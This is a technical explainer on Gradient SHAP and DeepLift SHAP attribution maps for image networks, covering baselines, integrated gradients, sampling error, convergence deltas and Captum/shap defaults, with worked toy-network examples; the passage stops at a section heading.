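# Gradient SHAP and DeepLift SHAP for images: random baselines, noise and the stability of attribution maps

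## Shapley values, baselines and integrated gradients

Gradient SHAP and DeepLift SHAP are methods for explaining the output of a neural network that takes images as input. Each produces an attribution map, an array the size of the image that scores every pixel's contribution to one output of the network, such as the score of the class "fireboat". A pixel's score is positive if it raised the output and negative if it lowered it. In a colour image, the software separately scores each of the three numbers that make up a pixel. Both methods compute the scores by comparing the image with many reference images and averaging the results. They aim to compute a form of the Shapley value, though in general neither does so exactly. Lloyd Shapley introduced this value into game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players.

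Attribution maps are mainly used to check what a network relies on. For example, if a network predicts a medical condition from a scan, a map could show the doctor which part of the scan led to the prediction (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*).

### What it means for a pixel to be absent

Saying that a pixel contributed 0.3 to an output means comparing the output with and without that pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this comparison to the way people assign blame, which always involves considering what would have happened without the cause. But an ordinary image network has no input value that means "missing". Its first layer needs a number in every position, and even zero is an ordinary pixel value, often black. Someone therefore has to choose values to represent absence, and a reference image that supplies them is called a baseline.

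Even a linear model's attributions depend on a choice of baseline. The obvious contribution of feature i is its weight times its value, which implicitly compares that value with zero. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) show how arbitrary this comparison can be in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. They write one linear model in two equivalent ways, with the gender feature coding men as 0 in one version and as 1 in the other. Both versions make the same predictions for everybody, but with a baseline of all zeros, the gender feature scores 0 for a man in the first version and −10 for the same man in the second. Pixel values have the same problem, since zero means white for a network trained on photographic negatives.

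### The Shapley value and its cost

Suppose for now that the question of absence has an answer, and write v(S) for the network's output when the pixels in the set S are present and all others absent. Adding pixel i to S changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the pixel's marginal contribution. Its size depends on S. A pixel on a cat's ear may matter a good deal when the rest of the head is missing and hardly at all when the whole cat is there. The Shapley value is a weighted average over all the possible sets:

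$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all n pixels and |S| is the number of pixels in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the pixels in S come before pixel i in a random ordering of all n pixels. The Shapley value of pixel i is therefore often easier to think of as the average change in the output when pixel i is switched on, taken over all n! orders of switching on the pixels one at a time.

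The usual argument for this particular average is that it alone satisfies a short list of axioms. In the version that Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use, there are four:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output with every pixel present minus the output with none. In work on neural networks this property usually goes by the name of completeness.
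- Dummy: a pixel that never changes the output gets a score of zero.
- Symmetry: two pixels that play interchangeable roles get equal scores.
- Linearity: if the output is a weighted sum of two other outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Lundberg and Lee required completeness, a score of zero for absent features, and consistency, meaning that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's marginal contribution stays the same or grows in every context. They held that only the Shapley value meets these conditions, which would make symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample, a rule that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting change in the model's output.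 If the model is the product of three features, all equal to 1 and with 0 standing for absence, the last feature added gets all the credit, although the three are interchangeable. This rule meets all of Lundberg and Lee's conditions, so symmetry must be required separately.

The bigger limitation is that the axioms apply to a value function v, which a neural network does not define. Two people who define a feature's absence differently can both compute correct Shapley values and get different maps.

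The Shapley formula needs v(S) for every subset of pixels, and n pixels have 2ⁿ subsets. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 3,011 digits. Chen and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast exact method for all models is unlikely. Fast exact methods exist for linear models and decision trees, but only approximations are available for ordinary deep networks.

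### One baseline, or a distribution of them

The simplest way to define v is to fill in absent pixels from a single baseline. With f for the network, x for the image and x′ for the baseline,

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\; x'_{N \setminus S})$$

which means: run the network on a hybrid image that takes the pixels in S from x and the rest from x′. Sundararajan and Najmi call the result Baseline Shapley. One consequence follows directly. A pixel that has the same value in the image and in the baseline always scores zero, because switching it on changes nothing.

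Where no single baseline is the obvious one, an alternative is to draw baselines at random from a probability distribution D, the baseline distribution, and average:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S;\; x'_{N \setminus S})\bigr]$$

The Shapley value of this v is the random-baseline Shapley value, the exact quantity against which the rest of the subject measures Gradient SHAP and DeepLift SHAP. Because of linearity it makes no difference whether one averages the outputs first and then computes scores, or computes a separate map for each baseline and averages the maps. Completeness now takes the form

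$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[f(x')]$$

so the scores share out the difference between the output for this image and the average output over the baselines.

Each baseline here is a whole image. Drawing each pixel separately from its own range of values gives different results, as Sundararajan and Najmi show with the function x₁ × x₂. If the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally likely, the average baseline output is 0.5, and the scores for the input (1, 1) must sum to 0.5. If the two features are drawn independently, the average falls to 0.25 and the scores must sum to 0.75.

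Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP values differently, setting v(S) to the conditional expectation of the output, which is its average over inputs that agree with x on every feature in S. This is awkward for images, because once S contains a few dozen pixels, hardly any other image in a dataset will agree with x on all of them. The definition is also open to an objection in principle, because it can credit features that the model ignores. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is y² and ignores its other feature, x, but in the data x = 5 occurs only together with y = 5. Learning that x = 5 then reveals y, so the conditional definition splits the credit evenly, about 11.25 each. Chen and colleagues are less critical, since an auditor who suspects that a model uses a protected attribute through a proxy can want this kind of shared credit. The random-baseline version seems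 better for finding out which inputs the network itself responds to, but it relies on hybrid images that may look like nothing in the training data.

Lundberg and Lee derived a computable form from the conditional definition by assuming that the features are independent, in which case the two definitions coincide. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent. The documentation of a SHAP method is referring to this step when it lists feature independence as an assumption.

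### A toy network

A network with two inputs is small enough to work out completely:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + x_2 - 1\bigr)$$

ReLU, the most common nonlinearity in image networks, keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In this example, x₁ and x₂ are the two pixels of an image. The image to explain is (2, 2), and its output is 2. The two baselines, A = (0, 0) and B = (2, 0), are equally likely.

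| Pixels present | Hybrid with A | Output | Hybrid with B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ | (2, 0) | 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| x₂ | (0, 2) | 1 | (2, 2) | 2 |
| both | (2, 2) | 2 | (2, 2) | 2 |

Two pixels can be switched on in only two orders. With baseline A, switching on x₁ first adds 0, and switching on x₂ next adds 2. In the other order, each pixel adds 1. The averages are 0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂. With baseline B, x₁ already has its final value, so it gets 0 and x₂ gets 2. Averaged over the two baselines, the exact random-baseline Shapley values are (0.25, 1.75). They sum to 2, which is the output for the image minus the average baseline output of zero.

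Averaging baselines A and B first gives the single image (1, 0), and the same calculation with that image as the baseline gives (0.5, 1.5). This shortcut would be exact in a linear model, but here it doubles the score of x₁.

### Integrated gradients

Gradient-based scores take much less computation, because one backward pass through a network gives the derivative of the output with respect to every pixel. But a derivative describes only how the output changes very close to the image. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. The output changes by 1 between the baseline 0 and the input 2, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so a score taken from the gradient attributes none of the change to x.

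Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image and multiply by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The path position α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. With a black baseline, the points on the path are darker copies of the image. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the input change of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

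That follows from completeness, which has a short proof. By the chain rule, the rate at which f changes as α increases is the sum over all pixels of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the partial derivative for pixel i. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 shows that f(x) − f(x′) equals the sum of the integrated gradients. The proof requires f to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which Sundararajan and colleagues note is true of networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling.

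Integrated gradients with a zero baseline is the formula that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley gave in 1974 for dividing the cost of a project among participants who each demand some quantity of it. Sundararajan and Najmi explain how it extends the ordinary Shapley value. They divide the change in each of the n pixels from baseline to image into m equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, and compute Shapley values for the n × m players. A random order of these players gives a path from baseline to image that changes one pixel by one step at a time. As m grows, the paths concentrate around the straight line from baseline to image, and for a smooth f the sum of each pixel's Shapley values approaches its integrated gradient. The ordinary Shapley value is the case m = 1, where each pixel changes in a single jump.

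Different paths give different scores. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients assigns the entire change to x₁, the smaller input all along the line, while the Shapley value assigns one half to each. They call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective. (Sundararajan and Najmi use a similar example with input (5, 1) and print Baseline Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5; their own definition gives 0.5 and 0.5.)

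Further axioms do not decide between the two methods either, since Sundararajan and Najmi derive a uniqueness theorem for each. Integrated gradients is the only method that also satisfies proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the input values when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), it gives scores of 180 and 36, the same five-to-one ratio as the inputs, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Baseline Shapley is the only method that also satisfies demand monotonicity, which requires that raising a feature never lowers its score if the output never falls as that feature rises.

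Integrated gradients have strong practical advantages for images. Estimating Shapley values from a single random order of the pixels in a 100 by 100 image takes 10,000 runs of the network, while Sundararajan and colleagues report that a whole map of integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. The straight path from baseline to image also avoids inputs that combine some pixels from the image with others from the baseline, which they suspect of producing artefacts.

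Integrated gradients needs a baseline, and with a black baseline every black pixel gets a score of zero. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, therefore averaged integrated gradients over a distribution of baselines and called the result expected gradients. The scores sum to the model's output for the image minus its average output over the baselines. Shapley values with random baselines have the same total but may divide it differently among the pixels.

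### Sampling error and bias

Averages over very large sets of orders or baselines have to be estimated by random sampling. The simplest estimator of the random-baseline Shapley value draws one baseline and one order of the pixels, switches the pixels over in that order, and records each change in the output. It then averages these records over many repeats. In the toy network, a single repeat gives x₁ a score of 1 if it combines baseline A with x₂ first, and 0 in the three other cases. The average over many repeats approaches the correct value, 0.25, and the typical error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of repeats, from about 0.43 after one to about 0.04 after a hundred. This is sampling error, the part of a map that would change if someone repeated the random draws. Bias is the gap between the value a method converges to and the exact random-baseline Shapley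 value, and more repeats don't reduce it. On the min function above, for example, integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit however finely one computes the integral. In their survey of 24 algorithms, Chen and colleagues class the sampling of random orders as unbiased but subject to variance, and DeepLIFT, the method underneath DeepLift SHAP, as biased but free of variance. They class DeepLIFT's average over many baselines the same way, which is correct for a fixed set of baselines, but the map changes when a new set is drawn.

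### Where the names come from

The terminology is confusing because several groups worked on nearly the same thing at about the same time. DeepLIFT first appeared in a 2016 preprint, *Not Just a Black Box*, but *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents the better-known version. The method passes differences from a reference input back through the network layer by layer, using finite differences where ordinary backpropagation uses derivatives. Shrikumar and colleagues call the baseline a "reference" and completeness "summation-to-delta". They already averaged scores over several references in their work on DNA sequences, and they described DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values.

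They credited the connection to Lundberg and Lee, whose precursor to SHAP, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), used the term "Expectation Shapley" values. The 2017 SHAP paper, which calls completeness "local accuracy", proposed Deep SHAP, a combination of DeepLIFT and Shapley values that used the average input as its single reference. This shortcut gave (0.5, 1.5) in the toy network. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) treated the single reference as a flaw and replaced it with a background distribution. Averaging over many baselines is now the standard form.

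The SHAP paper contains no gradient-based method, although the *Algorithm Descriptions* in the documentation of Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, cite it as the paper behind Gradient SHAP. A comment in the source code of Captum's Gradient SHAP class names GradientExplainer, from Lundberg's own library shap, as the original implementation, and shap's documentation describes GradientExplainer as expected gradients. Documentation for an R interpretability package, published by the epidemiological research institute BIPS in Bremen, also gives "GradSHAP" as another name for expected gradients.

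| Method averaged over baselines | Class in shap | Class in Captum |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | GradientExplainer | GradientShap |
| DeepLIFT | DeepExplainer | DeepLiftShap |

Classes in the same row share an idea but are not interchangeable. For example, Captum's description of Gradient SHAP includes a step that adds Gaussian noise to the input, while the definition of expected gradients has no such step.

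## How Gradient SHAP computes a map

Gradient SHAP estimates expected gradients, the average of integrated gradients over a baseline distribution. Computing that average directly requires a separate integral for each baseline, along the path from that baseline to the image. With 100 baselines and 50 points on each path, a single map would take 5,000 gradient computations. Gradient SHAP instead estimates both the integral and the average over baselines from one set of random samples, and the user chooses how many to take.

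### From two averages to one

The definition of expected gradients has the integral inside the average over baselines:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\right]$$

Erion and colleagues rewrite this as a single expectation. The integral from 0 to 1 is just the average gradient over path positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ does not depend on α, so it can move inside that average. What remains is an average over α within an average over baselines, which equals one average over random pairs of a baseline and a path position:

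$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

To estimate it, one draws n such pairs and averages the expression in brackets:

$$\hat{\phi}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl(x_i - x'^{(j)}_i\bigr)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'^{(j)} + \alpha^{(j)}(x - x'^{(j)})\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each term of the sum is one draw. The estimate is correct on average for any number of draws n, including n = 1, so n affects only the sampling error.

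For a fixed number of gradients, drawing a new baseline for each path position usually gives a better estimate of expected gradients than sampling many positions on the path from one baseline. In the toy network, integrated gradients gives (1, 1) with baseline A and (0, 2) with baseline B, so expected gradients is their average, (0.5, 1.5). Sampling a thousand positions on the path from A would estimate (1, 1) very accurately but give no information about B.

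Erion and colleagues penalised networks for undesirable attributions, so they wanted scores that needed little enough computation to be used at every training step. They report that one draw per image is enough for this, since training averages over many steps. A map made for viewing gets no such averaging, and they took 100 draws for the example maps in their paper.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, observe that expected gradients converges more slowly than integrated gradients with the same number of samples, and they used 500 samples for their own image maps. One reason for the slower convergence is that the baselines vary as well as the path positions. Another is that expected gradients picks the positions at random, while integrated gradients normally spaces them evenly, which covers the line better. On the toy network's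 line from baseline A, the gradient is zero for α below 0.5 and constant above it. Ten evenly spaced positions from 0.05 to 0.95 put five in each half and give exactly (1, 1), but ten random positions split five and five only about 25% of the time.

### The algorithm step by step

For one image, a baseline pool and n draws, the GradientShap class in Captum does the following:

1. Make n copies of the image.
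2. If the user has set a noise level above zero, add Gaussian noise to each copy, with a separate random number for every pixel.
3. Draw one baseline from the pool for each copy.
4. Draw one path position α between 0 and 1 for each copy.
5. Form the interpolated image, α times the copy plus (1 − α) times the baseline.
6. Run the network on the interpolated image and backpropagate from the chosen output, which gives a gradient for every pixel.
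7. Multiply each pixel's gradient by the copy's value minus the baseline's value at that pixel.
8. Average the n results.

Captum's GradientShap is built mostly from a general wrapper called NoiseTunnel, which makes noisy copies of an input, applies any attribution method to each and averages the results. GradientShap runs this wrapper around a small class that handles the interpolation, gradient and multiplication. This is why the documentation describes the number of draws, `n_samples`, as the number of noisy examples to generate. The parameter matters just as much with the noise off, because the identical copies still get different baselines and path positions.

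The user can supply the baseline pool as an array of images or as a function that generates one, possibly from the input. All images in a batch share the pool. This can confuse people who have used Captum's integrated gradients, which accepts a batch of eight images with eight baselines, one for each image. GradientShap accepts the same array but treats it as a pool, so any image may get any of the eight baselines. The pool can also be larger than the number of draws, but then some of its baselines won't affect the map.

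Each copy uses a single α for all its pixels and, in a colour image, for all three channels. This keeps the interpolated image on the straight line between baseline and copy, which the proof of completeness relies on. For example, the function x₁²x₂ rises by 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). With a shared α, the average gradients are 2/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂, so the scores sum to 1. With an independent α for each pixel, the average gradients would be 1/2 and 1/3, and the scores would fall short by 1/6 however many samples were drawn.

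Sharing α also makes sampling errors correlated across pixels, rather than independent speckle. A draw that lands where the network's output is flat gives a map close to zero everywhere, while one that lands where the output is climbing steeply makes many scores too large at once.

### Draws on the toy network

Suppose the software draws baseline A and α = 0.7 for the toy network. The interpolated image is (1.4, 1.4), where both ReLUs are on and the gradient is 1 for each pixel. Multiplying the gradient by the input minus the baseline, (2, 2), gives scores of (2, 2). With α = 0.3, the interpolated image is (0.6, 0.6), where both ReLUs are off, and the scores are (0, 0). With baseline B, x₁ is 2 and both ReLUs are on everywhere on the line, so every draw gives scores of (0, 2).

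| Baseline | Path position | Gradient | Input minus baseline | Scores | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | below 0.5 | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 1/4 |
| A | above 0.5 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 1/4 |
| B | any | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 1/2 |

The mean is (0.5, 1.5), as it should be for expected gradients. No single draw gives this result or anything very near it.

Five draws can't give x₁ its expected score of 0.5 either. The score is 0.4 times the number of draws that came out as (2, 2), so it can only be 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. The chance that none of the five is (2, 2) is (3/4)⁵, or about 24%, so nearly one run in four would give a score of zero and make it look as if the network ignores x₁. About one run in ten would give a score of 1.2 or more, which is far too high. With 200 draws, the chance of a zero score is around 10⁻²⁵, and the typical error falls from about 0.39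 to about 0.06.

More draws bring the map closer to (0.5, 1.5), but the exact random-baseline Shapley values are (0.25, 1.75). Captum's documentation describes Gradient SHAP as an approximation of SHAP values only when the features are independent and the model is linear between the input and the baselines. The second condition fails here because the toy network isn't linear between A and (2, 2).

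### The convergence delta

Completeness offers a way of checking a map, because the scores should add up to a known difference in output. Captum calls the discrepancy the convergence delta, and computes it as the sum of the scores minus the difference between the outputs at the end and the start of the path. For draw j without noise this is

$$\delta_j = \sum_i \phi_i^{(j)} - \bigl[f(x) - f(x'^{(j)})\bigr]$$

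For integrated gradients, the delta is a reasonable measure of numerical error. In the example in Captum's README, the deltas are below one millionth, and the advice is to increase the number of steps if the delta's absolute value is large.

The same reading is wrong for Gradient SHAP, where each delta comes from a single draw. Each draw multiplies the gradient at one point by the whole distance from baseline to image, so the result need not match the whole change in output. In the toy network, the output rises by 2 from either baseline. A draw of (0, 0) has a delta of −2, a draw of (2, 2) has a delta of +2, and a draw of (0, 2) has a delta of 0. Half of all draws are off by the full change in output, even though the method is working correctly.

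Only the average of the deltas is informative, since completeness guarantees that their expected value is zero. Captum leaves the averaging to the user. For two images and four draws per image, it returns eight deltas, and the README includes a line of code that averages them for each image. The documentation of NoiseTunnel describes the delta as already averaged over the copies, but its code returns the full list. The deltas must keep their signs when they are averaged. For the toy network, the average of their absolute values would be about 1 after any large number of draws.

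The average has its own sampling error, typically about 0.63 for five draws on the toy network and 0.1 for 200. So even with 200 draws, a discrepancy of 5% of the output is not unusual. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest comparing the discrepancy with the size of the output and taking more samples if it is relatively large. They were discussing integrated gradients, but the heuristic also applies to the averaged delta.

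A large average delta is good evidence that a map needs more draws, but a small one is much weaker evidence that it has enough. The delta checks one sum, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 scores, so errors in different pixels can cancel. In the toy network, the average delta is zero whenever (0, 0) and (2, 2) are drawn equally often, which happens in about 25% of runs with five draws. The score of x₁ in those runs is 0, 0.4 or 0.8. In one run out of 32, all five draws are baseline B, so every delta is zero, but the map is (0, 2).

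In a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so each draw satisfies completeness exactly for its own baseline and every delta is zero up to rounding. The scores still depend on which baselines were drawn, so two runs can give quite different maps with perfect deltas. Captum's formula cannot detect this because it compares each draw with the output at that draw's own baseline. A stricter check compares the sum of the finished map with the output for the image minus the average output over the whole pool. This requires one extra forward pass per baseline, and it also tests only a sum.

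Noise makes the delta even less useful as a check, because Captum uses the output for the noisy copy as the end of the path. The README example has a small network with three input features, baselines very close to zero and noise with a standard deviation of 0.09. All eight deltas lie between −0.041 and 0, yet the first feature of the first input scores −0.15, compared with −0.59 for integrated gradients with a zero baseline. This input lies close to a point where one of the ReLUs switches on, and the noise can push copies across it. Its three scores add up to −3.36, compared with −3.15 for integrated gradients, but its average delta is only −0.003.

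### Default settings in the two libraries

GradientShap and its counterpart in shap, GradientExplainer, have essentially the same sampling loop but different defaults. In an excerpt from shap's TensorFlow code in the Chinese blog post *背景知识* ("background knowledge"), the loop draws a baseline and one α for each sample, adds any noise before interpolating, and averages the gradients times the differences.

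| | GradientShap | GradientExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Draws per image | 5 | 200 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0 | 0 |
| Outputs explained | the chosen target | all, unless the user asks for the top few |
| Copies processed together | all | 50 |
| Optional check on the result | convergence delta for each draw | variances |

Noise is off by default in both classes, so at default settings they estimate plain expected gradients, even though Captum's description includes a noise step. GradientShap sets the noise level to 0, overriding NoiseTunnel's default of 1, so anyone who uses NoiseTunnel directly gets noise unless they change that default.

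The difference in the number of draws matters far more. At the same noise level, the sampling error with 200 draws is about six times smaller than with five. A default of five is fine for testing that the code runs, but it seems much too low for a map that anyone will interpret, given that Erion and colleagues used 100 draws and Sturmfels and colleagues used 500. Someone who switches from shap to Captum and keeps the default settings may well conclude that the method is noisier in Captum, when only the number of draws has changed.

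shap can optionally return the variances of individual scores, which can reveal an unreliable pixel even when the map's total is correct. Captum's NoiseTunnel can compute the variance across copies instead of the mean, but GradientShap always uses the mean. A Captum user can still see the variation by calling GradientShap repeatedly and comparing the maps.

### What a map costs

Each draw takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists the number of samples passed through the network as images times draws for Gradient SHAP and images times steps for integrated gradients. A map from 200 draws therefore takes about as much computation as integrated gradients with 200 steps and a single baseline. A large pool of baselines, such as 10,000, mainly takes up memory and adds almost no computing time.

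To compute the convergence delta when requested, Captum runs the network two more times for every draw, once at the baseline and once at the copy. It does this even with the noise off, when all copies of an image have the same output.

Memory is often the tighter limit in Captum, because GradientShap sends all the copies through the network in one batch. For a single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, 200 copies contain about 30 million numbers, or 120 megabytes in 32-bit precision. The activations inside a deep network usually need many times more memory. NoiseTunnel has a setting for processing the copies in smaller groups, but GradientShap doesn't expose it. Users can easily work around this by calling GradientShap several times and averaging the maps. Forty calls with five fresh draws each are statistically equivalent to one call with 200. GradientExplainer avoids the problem by splitting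 its 200 draws into batches of 50.

By default, shap's GradientExplainer explains every output of the network, and each output needs its own backward passes, so the number of outputs can largely determine the computing time. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the default 200 draws would require 200,000 gradients per image. Setting `ranked_outputs` to 2 limits the explanation to the two highest-scoring classes and reduces the number of gradients to 400.

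### Leaving out the difference from the baseline

Setting Captum's `multiply_by_inputs` option to `False` skips the multiplication by the input minus the baseline. The result is the average gradient at random points on the lines between the baselines and the image. In Captum's terminology, this is local attribution, and the usual version is global attribution.

The two versions can rank pixels differently. Without the multiplication, a draw on the toy network gives (0, 0) with probability 1/4 and (1, 1) with probability 3/4, so both pixels score 0.75. With the multiplication, x₂ scores three times as much as x₁. The average gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a pixel, on average along the lines. It does not account for how much the pixel's value changes between baseline and image, so a pixel with the same value in the image and in every baseline can still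 get a high score.

Completeness no longer applies to these scores because they are rates of change, not shares of an output difference. Captum still computes a convergence delta for them if the user requests one. On the toy network, the average delta tends to −0.5, but this value does not indicate whether the scores have converged.

### Attribution to a hidden layer

Both libraries can also score the units of a hidden layer instead of the pixels. SHAP's tutorial *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* does this for an early convolutional layer of VGG16, an image classifier. The tutorial's stated reason is that a prediction is easier to explain from a layer nearer the output. The map then has the layer's dimensions, in this case 112 by 112 positions with 128 channels each, so it is coarser than the image and its channels must be combined before it can be displayed.

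The same layer name can give different maps in shap and Captum. By default, Captum's LayerGradientShap scores the layer's outputs, while shap scores its inputs. Captum's `attribute_to_layer_input` option switches the scoring to inputs.

LayerGradientShap also generally fails to satisfy completeness, even after infinitely many draws, although according to Captum's documentation its scores should sum to the difference in output. It still interpolates between the baseline and the image in pixel space. It then takes the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's activations at the interpolated image, and multiplies this by the layer's activations for the image minus those for the baseline. Computing that difference requires two further forward passes per draw.

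The toy network shows this. Treat ReLU(x₁ − 1) and x₂ as the two units of a hidden layer. Their values are (1, 2) for the image and (0, 0) for baseline A. On the line from A, the output's gradient with respect to both units is 0 for α below 0.5 and 1 above it, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the change in activations gives (0.5, 1), which sums to 1.5, although the output rises by 2. The sum is too small because the first unit stays at zero for the first half of the line and rises only in the second half, where the gradient is 1. Multiplying the average gradient by the total change treats that rise as steady along the whole line. Baseline B gives (0, 2), which is correct. Over both baselines the scores average (0.25, 1.5), and the average delta settles at −0.25.

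Interpolating in a straight line between the activations themselves removes the discrepancy. Captum's Layer Integrated Gradients does this, and for baseline A it would give (2/3, 4/3), which sums to 2 as required. GradientExplainer does the same in the TensorFlow example in *背景知识*, where the user computes the layer's activations for the image and the baselines and passes them in as the data. With Captum's LayerGradientShap, a persistent average delta may therefore come from the method itself, and more draws won't remove it.

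## How DeepLift SHAP computes a map

Like Gradient SHAP, DeepLift SHAP compares an image with a pool of baselines and averages the results, but it doesn't take gradients at random points between the baseline and the image. For each baseline, it runs the network on both the image and the baseline, records how much every unit inside the network changed between the two runs, and uses those changes to divide up the change in the output. This single-baseline procedure is called DeepLIFT.

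### The Rescale rule

Write Δ for a quantity's value on the image minus its value on the baseline. DeepLIFT is built on multipliers. Shrikumar and colleagues define the multiplier m(x, t) from a unit x to a later unit t as C(x, t), the part of Δt that x accounts for, divided by Δx:

$$m(x, t) = \frac{C(x, t)}{\Delta x}$$

A multiplier is like a derivative, but it is measured over the whole change from baseline to image instead of an infinitesimal step. If x changes by 2 and its multiplier is 0.5, x accounts for a change of 1 in t.

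For a linear operation, such as a convolution or a fully connected layer, the multiplier is simply the weight. Bias terms are the same in both runs, so they cancel and never receive any credit. For a nonlinearity with one input, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δoutput/Δinput. Multipliers then combine across layers just as derivatives do. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the units of a layer between pixel i and a later unit t, then

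$$m(x_i, t) = \sum_k m(x_i, h_k)\, m(h_k, t)$$

Because of this chain rule, a library can reuse ordinary backpropagation and only has to change what happens at the nonlinearities. Captum does it in four steps:

1. Put the image and the baseline into one batch and run the network on both.
2. At each nonlinearity, store the inputs and outputs from both runs.
3. Backpropagate from the chosen output, replacing each nonlinearity's gradient by Δoutput/Δinput.
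4. Multiply the result for each pixel by the image's value minus the baseline's value.

One baseline therefore takes one forward and one backward pass, far less computation than integrated gradients.

The finite differences also avoid some sudden jumps in attribution. Shrikumar and colleagues use the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10, whose output is zero until the input x exceeds 10. Just above that point, gradient times input assigns slightly more than 10 to x and −10 to the bias, although the output is barely above zero. DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero assigns x only the tiny change in output.

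### The toy network, layer by layer

With baseline A = (0, 0), the two runs of the toy network give these values:

| Quantity | Image (2, 2) | Baseline A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| ReLU(x₁ − 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Output | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first ReLU turns an input change of 2 into an output change of 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. The second turns a change of 3 into a change of 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. Pixel x₂ passes only through the second ReLU, so its score is 2/3 × 2 = 1.333. Pixel x₁ passes through both, so its multiplier is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and its score is 1/3 × 2 = 0.667.

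With baseline B = (2, 0), x₁ does not change, so its score is zero whatever its multiplier. The second ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1 and x₂ scores 2. Averaging (0.667, 1.333) and (0, 2) gives the DeepLift SHAP map, (0.333, 1.667). Expected gradients gave (0.5, 1.5), and the exact random-baseline Shapley values are (0.25, 1.75).

The difference from integrated gradients comes entirely from baseline A, where integrated gradients gives (1, 1). The two methods agree for a single ReLU because Δoutput/Δinput is the ReLU's average slope between its two input values. With two ReLUs in a row, DeepLIFT averages each slope and then multiplies the averages, while integrated gradients multiplies the slopes at each point on the path and then averages the products. On the path from A, both ReLUs switch on at the halfway point, so the average product is 1/2, compared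 with 1/3 for DeepLIFT's product of averages.

### Why the scores add up

DeepLIFT satisfies completeness layer by layer. The changes entering a linear layer, multiplied by their weights, add up to the change leaving it. At a nonlinearity, the multiplier times the input change equals the output change by definition. The total attribution therefore stays the same from the output back to the pixels. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) prove this by induction in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* for any chain of models in which each link satisfies completeness.

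Their proof also covers the layers in between. In the toy network with baseline A, the hidden units ReLU(x₁ − 1) and x₂ change by 1 and 2, and each has a multiplier of 2/3. Their scores are therefore 0.667 and 1.333, which add up to 2. LayerGradientShap's scores for the same two units added up to only 1.5.

### When a unit's input hardly changes

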